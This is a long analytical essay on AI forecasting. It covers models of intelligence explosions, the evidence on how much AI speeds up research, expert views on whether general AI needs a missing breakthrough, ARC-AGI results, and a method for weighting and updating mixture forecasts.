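| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 2.09 | 8 months |

The lowest and highest values are the ends of the 90% credible interval for one of the three areas. In two of the areas, the interval extends below 1, so the data do not show whether there would be any acceleration.

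Chan and colleagues give further reasons for doubt. The estimates of r come from years when computing power grew quickly, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates too high. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make them too low. Economists have also tested this kind of equation only on fields that grow by a few percent a year.

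The 17 months start from full automation of AI research, which has not happened. If AI cannot fully automate research without a conceptual breakthrough, the wait for that breakthrough comes before the 17 months.

### When improvements arrive at random

In Chan and colleagues' equation, progress is smooth and the dates are exact. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the feedback but replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies quality by a fixed factor, as in Aghion and Howitt's growth model, but here improvements arrive faster as A rises, at a rate proportional to A^0.39 for the values above.

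If r is above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time, which Li and colleagues call the explosion. Chan and colleagues think the equation stops being valid at that point, since physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Li and colleagues prove that randomness does not change the threshold. In their model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the size of the improvements.

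The size does affect the timing. Suppose the average wait for the first improvement is w, and each later wait is on average a fraction f of the one before. The average waits add up to w(1 + f + f² + …), and because the waits are independent and exponential, their variances add up to w²(1 + f² + f⁴ + …). Therefore:

mean = w / (1 − f)

standard deviation / mean = √((1 − f) / (1 + f))

If each improvement doubles A, f is 0.76 and the standard deviation is 37% of the mean. If the improvements are small, f is close to 1, so the total time is a sum of many similar waits and its relative spread is small. If they are very large, f is close to zero and nearly all the time is spent waiting for the first one, so the forecast is almost the same as for a single breakthrough.

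Li and colleagues compare sizes while keeping the initial average growth in log A fixed, equivalent to A doubling every 4.5 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average first wait | Mean time to explosion | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
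| Doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress comes in larger jumps, the average date is later, but a very early date is more likely. A planner who assumed smooth progress would expect an explosion after 16.7 months and see almost no chance of one within twelve. If progress came in tenfold jumps, the chance of an explosion within twelve months would be one in five.

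Li and colleagues say these figures illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts. The size of an improvement is a free parameter that nobody has measured, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. Each row also assumes that all improvements are the same size. Li and colleagues show that mixing sizes makes the date less predictable for a given average wait, so a field with many small advances and an occasional breakthrough would be harder to forecast than one with equal steps.

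### Uncertainty that does not go away

As the explosion approaches, uncertainty about its date shrinks in absolute terms but not relative to the time remaining. After each improvement, the same pattern of waits starts again with every wait shortened by the same factor, so the mean and standard deviation of the remaining time shrink in proportion. With doublings, the forecaster begins with a mean of 19 months and a standard deviation of 7. After nine doublings, the mean is 1.7 months and the standard deviation is 0.6, which is still 37% of the mean.

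Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to put in place and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the explosion. If improvements are doublings, work has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it is already too late to meet that target.

It is also hard to tell that an explosion has begun. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows the starting rate, and has to decide whether improvements are arriving steadily or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. With 1% improvements, she needs to see 130, which takes 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the explosion. With doublings, she needs nine, which takes 17 months and leaves less than two months. With tenfold jumps, she decides about eight days before the explosion on average. Real observers would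 do worse, because they see papers and product releases and do not know when each idea first worked.

All of this assumes that r is known. When r is only slightly above 1, the explosion is certain but may take extremely long, and averaging over such values makes the expected wait infinite. Li and colleagues use a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. These long waits come from uncertainty about r. If r is known to be 1.39, the explosion rarely takes five years, even when progress comes in tenfold jumps.

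### The effect of a fixed delay

An improvement cannot speed up research until laboratories use it, and training a new model can take three months or more. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the smooth version of the model, so that the research workforce depends on software from, say, three months earlier. This delay prevents an explosion, however high r is.

This is because the workforce for the next three months depends only on AI that already exists. That workforce is finite, so it makes finite progress, and A is still finite when the three months end. The same argument applies to every later three-month period. Li and colleagues prove that the random version with a fixed delay cannot explode either.

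Progress still accelerates despite the delay. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows by a factor of r over each period of delay. With an r of 1.39 and a three-month delay, it doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had doubled in quality forty times would reach eighty doublings about half a year later. General AI presumably needs some finite level of quality, so a delay postpones it but cannot rule it out. With the values above, a three-month delay roughly doubles the time needed for a 512-fold improvement.

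The proof requires the delay to stay the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, treats the length of each feedback round as variable. If AI makes training more efficient, the next model arrives sooner. If the first round took three months and each later round took three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year. Some changes also avoid the delay because they need no new training run, such as when an AI system improves the software that connects it to its tools.

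### More research or new concepts?

None of these models distinguishes a new concept from a better version of an old one. In the search models, the arrival rate is the number of attempts per year, d, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, p. AI clearly raises d, but this brings a missing concept sooner only if some of the additional attempts are of a kind that could find it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to measuring research labour as a single quantity, because that would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. Its own model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Becoming more efficient does not by itself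 let AI do the tasks it can't do yet. Chan and colleagues also observe that large numbers of mediocre researchers can't replace talented ones, but they conclude, more optimistically, that an AI that becomes more talented is worth more than their model assumes.

Whether AI speeds up the search for a missing concept or the engineering that follows can matter more to the date than the overall speed of research. Suppose general AI needs a concept that has a 3% chance of being found each year, followed by ten years of engineering. The median date is then 33 years away. If AI makes the engineering ten times as fast, the median falls to 24 years. If AI instead makes the concept ten times as likely to be found each year, without speeding up the engineering, the median falls to 12 years.

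### How much research AI does

The most striking figures from 2026 measure the volume of work. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its coding agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human. Li and colleagues point out that such figures measure activity, not effective research labour or r.

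AI can do a large share of the work and still speed up projects only slightly. If AI did 26% of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, projects would finish only 1.35 times as fast. An hour of an agent's work may also contribute much less than an hour of a researcher's, or occasionally much more.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the strength of the feedback directly. They ask whether AI progress would now accelerate without any more researchers or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

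Suppose a one-point rise in the index makes research x% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so they assume that x% more effort eventually makes algorithms x% more efficient. They also estimate, from the historical relationship between computing power and the index, that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The original one-point rise therefore leads to a further rise of 0.065x points. The feedback sustains itself if this further rise is more than one point, so x must be above about 15.

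To estimate x, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound rate of 9% a point, well below the threshold. They think the engineers probably overstated the gain, so the true figure may be lower.

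But 9% is an average, and the strength of the feedback is probably rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the gain per point would be 19%, which is above the threshold. The survey cannot show when the gain came. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself but could soon, and Chan and colleagues agree. Anyone who uses the growing-rate formula today therefore has to assume that computing power or the number of researchers will keep growing too.

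### Open-ended research

A self-reported gain in productivity doesn't show whether AI can make progress on a question with no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an AI agent each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

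The human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but they failed because of poor judgement. Both agents started with ideas much like the authors' initial ones, but abandoned the most ambitious within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

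Giving up so early does harm when breakthroughs are rare. Suppose an ambitious idea has a 20% chance of being right, and a small experiment would miss the effect 70% of the time even if the idea is right. A negative result should lower the chance only to 15%. An agent that drops ideas at that point can test many of them and still have almost no chance of finding one that needs persistence. In that case, AI raises d while lowering p.

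Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on a single model. But newer models have since surpassed both. The reviewers also saw some originality in the work. They scored the two papers 3 and 2 out of 4 on that measure, at least as high as their scores for quality.

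### Discoveries in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can find what people have missed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. According to Li and colleagues, the proof shows that a singularity can form in finite time when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI also supplied a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, called the problem apparently settled but said its evaluation would take time.

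On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, many of them with Lean versions. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, so counting each family once roughly halves the number of discoveries, and some families may contain no important new idea. To calculate a success rate from either number, a forecaster would also need to know how many problems the model attempted.

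The Navier–Stokes result is nevertheless hard to explain by the number of attempts alone. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so if the proof stands, AI found something that many skilled attempts had missed. But those mathematicians had stated the problem precisely, and a computer can check a proof step by step. Nobody has stated what concept general AI lacks, if it lacks one, and a promising idea about AI may take months of experiments to confirm. Success in mathematics is therefore evidence that AI can raise p for problems people have already posed, but weaker evidence that it can work out what the problem is or answer open-ended questions whose answers no program can check, like the two that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to answer.

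### Fast progress on part of the problem

AI could also greatly speed up some parts of AI research and leave the rest almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. Progress would then come in spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient and cannot improve the other, the total computing power needed falls by only about half.

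Computing power may also limit tests of new concepts. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If an idea can be tested only at the scale of the leading models, and both trends continue, the world's chips will support roughly a quarter fewer such tests each year, no matter how many AI researchers propose them. This limit matters much less if small experiments can predict what happens at large scale, as they already do for some properties of models.

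Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will remain less effective at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in unfamiliar environments, even as they improve rapidly on benchmarks. They also describe how an agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might make such a breakthrough, by discovering an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or one that lets a model keep learning after its release. Researchers who consider efficient learning the missing concept can already measure it, so an AI could search for a way to achieve it without anyone first explaining how it would work.

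## Does general AI still wait on a breakthrough, and how should a forecast allow for the doubt?

An arrival rate for breakthroughs is useful only to a forecaster who thinks general AI still needs one. The people who build the most capable AI systems disagree about whether it does, and one of the best known cut his estimate by several years between January and October 2026. The history of technology and recent test scores provide some evidence but don't settle the question. A forecaster can allow for the doubt by making one forecast that assumes a breakthrough is needed and another that assumes it isn't, then averaging the two.

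### What leading researchers expect

In January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that general AI would probably need one or two more big innovations, though scaling up existing ideas might be enough. He said AI still needed continual learning (the ability to keep learning after release), better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can consider at once, and better long-term planning. He put general AI five to ten years away, but his standard was high. The system would have to be able to produce a theory as original as general relativity and also match human physical skills.

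By October Hassabis expected general AI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents. It also reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public statements may not fully reflect his beliefs.

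Hassabis's dates imply a rate of breakthroughs if we treat the middle of each range as a median. With one breakthrough to go and no engineering afterwards, a median of 7.5 years means an arrival rate of 9% a year, and a median of 2.5 years means 28%. If general AI needs two breakthroughs in succession, the rates for each are 22% and 67%. Hassabis may think that breakthroughs became three times as likely over the nine months between his forecasts, or he may have decided that existing methods are enough or that somebody has already found part of what was missing.

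Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's optimism, prefers the older estimate. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he accepts the demanding definition from January and expects no general AI this decade. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on its Gemini models, took a middle position in May. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he thought that seven years earlier he would have called today's models general AI, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

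Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern image recognition, told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*. His company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which learn how an environment behaves and predict how an action will change it. Hassabis disagrees about language models and is sure that large models like today's will be a key component of general AI, if not the only one.

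LeCun's favourite evidence is that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, a comparison he made in Seoul in October. IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) also reports his explanation that code and mathematics consist of fairly predictable sequences, while most information about the physical world does not. The comparison is a little unfair, because the teenager has spent sixteen years learning how objects move before the first lesson, and it matters less to a forecaster who defines general AI by cognitive tasks alone.

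François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of reasoning, complained in 2024 that OpenAI had set back general AI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He thought the industry had concentrated too heavily on language models. In terms of the search models, his claim is that fewer people were testing other ideas, which lowered the arrival rate of a breakthrough outside language models.

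At the other extreme, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested while launching a product in September 2026 that people will eventually date the creation of general AI to around that time, and perhaps to his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports the doubts of outside researchers.

In the broadest survey, 76% of 475 AI researchers told the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). That 76% is the share of researchers who held this view, not the probability that a breakthrough is missing. If those researchers gave current approaches a 20% chance on average, and the rest gave them 70%, the overall average would be 32%, leaving a 68% chance that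 a breakthrough is missing. The survey is also more than eighteen months old, and AI researchers have mostly underestimated progress since then.

### Missing abilities and missing ideas

Hassabis's list is of abilities, and a laboratory may be able to supply a missing one without a new concept. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, suggested in December 2025 that companies could make up for the lack of continual learning by retraining a model regularly and letting it manage a huge store of files. Steady progress might make such workarounds good enough. Hassabis would prefer a model that changes itself as it learns, and in January he said nobody had yet found the technique for that.

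In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debates the question with Abram Demski, who expects general AI much sooner than he does. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a powerful mind requires many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search with rich feedback, and that people have so far found only a few unimpressive ones. AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, but he questions the inference that they will soon succeed at tasks requiring real originality. He points out that they need far more data than a person does, and that a person who knew as much as they do could do much more with that knowledge.

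Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at about the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learn from text written by humans, so the human level is where one would expect them to stall. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

He then argued, more convincingly, that laboratories change their methods when the old ones approach a limit. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. ChatGPT, released in 2022, also learned from human ratings, so the limit became people's ability to recognise a good answer. The reasoning models that followed in 2024 were also trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, so human judgement is no longer the limit on those problems.

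Two changes of method in about four years suggest a rate of 0.5 a year, although with so few events the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.8. At 0.5 a year, there is an 86% chance of at least one more change in the next four years. But the next change may not be the one that general AI needs. If each change has a chance θ of supplying what is missing, like the chance of a major innovation in Akcigit and Kerr's model, then λ is 0.5θ, which is 5% a year if θ is 10% and 0.5% a year if θ is 1%. Forecasters can't estimate θ from past changes, because nobody knows how close any of them came to general AI.

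Someone who had listened to the debate compared Demski's position to whack-a-mole. Researchers fix one shortcoming, another appears, and nobody can list them all in advance. Demski answered that people who work on capabilities can work this way because they can try again when they fail. That is a good reason to expect success eventually, but it is little help in predicting when, because each shortcoming could take years to fix and nobody knows how many there are.

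Demski also thought that the models might not have to overcome all their shortcomings, because if they become good enough at AI research, they could find the remaining ideas themselves. He cited the BabyLM Challenge as evidence that the need for vast amounts of data can be overcome. Researchers in the challenge train models on about as much language as a child encounters, and entrants matched GPT-2 by adjusting the design and going over the same data more often. That is encouraging, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Demski rated its writing as roughly that of a middle-school pupil.

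Both men agreed that the models of the time did poorly on new problems. Demski described a model that explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, without any mistake that he could find, but made basic errors when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unfamiliar way. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have made that example out of date. Benson-Tilsen's point still partly holds for open-ended research, where agents have done the engineering well but abandoned their best ideas too soon.

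### How often technologies jump

A forecaster would have more reason to expect a large jump in AI if such jumps were common in the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Computer chess, for example, jumped by slightly more than five years' worth in 2007. At the time of writing, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology, on measures people cared about, and it concluded that such jumps are rare.

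The group later searched more widely, and by 2020 it had counted ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. Because the group looked for likely cases and asked the public for suggestions, the count shows that very large jumps happen but not how often.

AI Impacts also considered the argument that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm, in which case finding it would cause a jump. It replied that people have discovered many simple things before, and jumps have still been rare. That is a reasonable reply, but it concerns how suddenly AI would improve after the discovery. A breakthrough need not cause a jump. The Wright brothers' first flight, in 1903, covered 120 feet, much less than a train could travel, so a chart of the longest journey by any vehicle would have shown nothing unusual that year.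 The rarity of jumps therefore suggests that measurements will probably show progress toward general AI before it arrives, but it is weak evidence that no concept is missing.

AI Impacts excluded cases where a measure first rises above zero, because this happens with every new technology. Those are the relevant cases for a forecaster waiting for an ability that no AI system has.

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for many years that most of the value of innovation comes from large numbers of small advances, and that AI is unlikely to be an exception. How far he is right depends on the distribution of their sizes. If sizes follow a Pareto distribution with exponent β, the largest fraction q of advances supplies this share of the total:

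q^(1 − 1/β)

The top 1% of advances supply 5% of all progress if β is 3, 22% if β is 1.5, and 66% if β is 1.1. Hanson's view is compatible with the first two values but not the third. Even if β is 3, the other 95% of progress may be useless for general AI until one particular advance arrives.

### Smooth curves made of separate ideas

Economic growth looks steady when it comes from many independent innovations, but progress can also look steady when most of it comes from one idea. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost. These measurements, combined with figures from other studies, accounted for a gain of less than a hundredfold. They then trained models of different sizes and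 found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of almost 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

A single discovery can produce years of smooth improvement if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new design's advantage is proportional to the computing power used for training, raised to the power 0.2. If computing power quadruples each year, the advantage grows 32% a year (4^0.2 ≈ 1.32) without any further discoveries. A forecaster who sees only the efficiency curve might think that researchers were steadily making small discoveries, and expect them to continue.

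Training on problems with checkable answers seems to have had a similar effect. METR's task lengths have doubled about every four months since reasoning models arrived, compared with seven months over the longer period. Other benchmarks sped up at about the same time. The new method made progress faster without causing a sudden jump. Kokotajlo suspects progress will slow again, because companies increased this training very quickly from a low base and can't keep doing so once it takes up most of their computing power.

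Smooth progress is even less informative about what is still missing. Suppose general AI requires ten abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. Nine start at zero and improve by ten points a year, while the tenth stays at zero because it depends on an undiscovered concept. The average rises by nine points a year and reaches 90 after ten years. Extrapolating that trend would put it at 100 about thirteen months later. But if the missing concept has a constant arrival rate of 5% a year, the median remaining wait at that point is 13.9 years, the same as at the start.

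In practice the omission would be harder to see, because an index may contain no test of the tenth ability. People who write benchmarks usually choose tasks that existing systems can partly do, since a test on which every system scores zero can't rank them. A forecaster looking for a missing component should therefore pay most attention to the rare tests that people find easy and AI systems fail.

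### What happened on ARC-AGI

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to be such a test. The first version consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while the same models improved enormously on other tests. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The ability had stayed close to zero for years, and most of it came from a change of method.

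He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation still thought something was missing. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), their report on the following year, concluded that the reasoning of leading models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that the models could reason only about the kinds of thing they had seen in training. The foundation designed its next test to expose this limit.

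*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes unfamiliar games in which an AI agent must explore, work out the goal and plan, without any instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games and that every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026. With tools built by people for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet told another outlet that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general AI.

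The rise took less than six months. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with one that lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning. Astra wrote down the rules of each game as a compact symbolic model and used it to plan. LeCun's argument that language models cannot build world models is harder to maintain after this result, although he has in mind the physical world, which is much messier.

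Several features of the test make the jump look larger than the underlying improvement. The headlines compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already reported tripling Sol's score without changing the model, by using a harness that let Sol keep its reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

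The scoring formula exaggerates jumps too. On each level a model receives:

(human actions / AI actions)²

A model can't score more than 100% on a level, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that solves a level with ten times as many actions as that player gets only 1%. Some of the leap from 7.8% to 62.7% was real, because the earlier models failed most levels outright. But the scoring can also make gradual progress look like a leap. If a model solved every level with the same efficiency, 7.8% would mean 3.6 times as many actions as the human and 62.7% would mean 1.3 times as many, an improvement by a factor of only 2.8.

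ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general AI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules. The results do weaken one argument for a missing breakthrough, since a shortcoming that looked fundamental in January was mostly gone by September. They also support Demski's observation that laboratories overcome such limits quickly. But researchers chose these shortcomings because they could test for them, and laboratories can train towards a test. An ability that nobody knows how to test could take much longer to develop.

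### A forecast without a breakthrough in it

The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, is one of the most detailed trend forecasts. It first extrapolates METR's task lengths to the point where AI could do all of a laboratory's coding. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best human researchers in research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The final stage covers what happens once AI does all the research.

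In the model, new ideas arrive continuously as research effort makes software more efficient, with each gain taking more effort than the last. No separate breakthrough has to happen first. The developers use their judgement, outside the model, to allow for the possibility that a concept is missing.

Kokotajlo considers two limitations of current systems especially plausible: poor continual learning and the amount of data they need. He thinks either might take only a few years to overcome, and that AI may be able to automate AI research without overcoming them. New concepts would then follow quickly. His forecast therefore depends on whether AI can automate research before the missing concept is found, which it can't do if good research taste requires that concept.

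Lifland moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Doubts of this kind push back the late end of a forecast far more than the median.

Kokotajlo also wondered whether to give new methods a yearly chance of changing the slope of the trend. Suppose general AI is ten doublings of task length away, each doubling takes seven months, and researchers find a method that shortens the doubling time to four months at a rate of 30% a year. The ten doublings take 70 months without the method and 40 months if somebody finds it today. The median time to general AI is 52 months. In this example, a breakthrough that speeds up the trend can move the date by at most two and a half years. If the trend cannot reach general AI without the breakthrough, the delay has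 no upper limit.

### Averaging two forecasts

A mixture forecast keeps the two possibilities apart until the end. Let w be the probability that current methods suffice, F₁(t) the chance of general AI within t years if they do, and F₂(t) the chance if a breakthrough is missing. Then:

P(T ≤ t) = w·F₁(t) + (1 − w)·F₂(t)

Suppose that if current methods suffice, general AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance within ten. If it needs a breakthrough, suppose it arrives at a constant rate of 4% a year, which gives an 18% chance within five years and 33% within ten. If there is a 60% chance that current methods suffice, the overall chance of general AI within ten years is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 33%, or 61%, and if there is only a 20% chance that they suffice, it falls to 42%.

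| Weight on current methods | Within five years | Within ten years | Median wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 80% | 5 years | 14 years |
| 60% | 37% | 61% | 7 years | 36 years |
| 20% | 25% | 42% | 13 years | 52 years |
| 0% | 18% | 33% | 17 years | 58 years |

The last two columns assume that the wait under current methods follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative. Assigning a 40% probability to a missing breakthrough adds only two years to the median but 22 years to the 90th percentile. Lifland's adjustments had a similar effect. Two people can therefore agree closely on the most likely dates while one of them has far more reason to prepare for a long wait.

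The forecaster has to average the probabilities from the two views, not their dates. The median arrival time is 5 years if current methods are enough and 17 years if a breakthrough is needed. With a 60% weight on the first view, the average of these medians is about 10 years. But the combined probability that general AI arrives by then is 61%, so the combined median is earlier than that.

The weight matters less if AI speeds up the search. If the 4% annual rate doubles every five years, the chance of a breakthrough within ten years rises from 33% to 58%. The mixture then gives 71% with a weight of 60% and 62% with a weight of 20%, so the difference shrinks from 19 percentage points to 9. The weight matters more if general AI needs two breakthroughs, one after the other, as Hassabis thought possible in January. At a constant annual rate of 4% for each, the chance of both within ten years is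 only 6%.

### Changing the weights

The weights should change as years pass without general AI, as they did for Davidson's rival models. If nothing has happened after t years, the new weight on current methods is:

w(1 − F₁(t)) / (w(1 − F₁(t)) + (1 − w)(1 − F₂(t)))

In the example, five empty years had a 50% chance if current methods suffice and an 82% chance if a breakthrough is missing. After five such years, a 60% weight on current methods sufficing therefore falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.33), or about 48%.

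| | At the start | After five empty years | After ten empty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on current methods, starting at 60% | 60% | 48% | 31% |
| Chance of general AI in the next five years | 37% | 38% | 29% |
| Weight on current methods, starting at 20% | 20% | 13% | 7% |
| Chance of general AI in the next five years | 25% | 24% | 21% |

If five years pass without general AI, the more optimistic forecaster gives almost the same chance of its arriving in the next five years as she gave for the first five. She is less confident that current methods suffice, but if they do, general AI is now closer. Someone who saw only her five-year forecasts could think she believed in a constant arrival rate, when in fact she has changed her mind a good deal about whether current methods suffice.

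Years without general AI may also mean that current methods work more slowly than she expected. If she had given general AI only a 30% chance of arriving within five years under current methods, five years without it would lower the weight she gives those methods to 56% instead of 48%. A forecaster who commits to a precise trend has to give it up sooner when it fails.

She doesn't have to wait five years for evidence. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that a model will learn continually from its own work within two years if current methods suffice, and a 30% chance if they don't. If a model does so, her probability that current methods suffice rises from 60% to 80%. If none does, it falls to 30%. The absence of general AI after two years would, by itself, lower it only to about 58%.

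She can also update on the ARC-AGI-3 scores. If she thinks such a fast rise was twice as likely in a world where current methods suffice, her weight on that view rises from 60% to 75%, and her chance of general AI within ten years rises from 61% to 68%. A sceptic who started with a weight of 20% would move to 33%, and their ten-year chance would rise from 42% to 49%. Chollet could reasonably use a ratio higher than two, since he had said in advance that a rapid rise would count as evidence. LeCun could use a ratio close to one, since the games have fixed rules and his doubts concern the physical world.

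These updates require a fixed meaning for "current methods". In 2022, one person could have said that imitating text would never be enough, and another that language models would be enough. The reasoning models of 2024 are language models that do more than imitate text, so both people could claim to be right. If a laboratory achieves continual learning with an unfamiliar algorithm, believers in current methods might call it an ordinary improvement, while sceptics might call it the missing breakthrough. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by writing down today which methods count as current. If a new concept later turns out to work, she should add it to the list and make a new forecast, with a new estimate of the chance that something else is missing.
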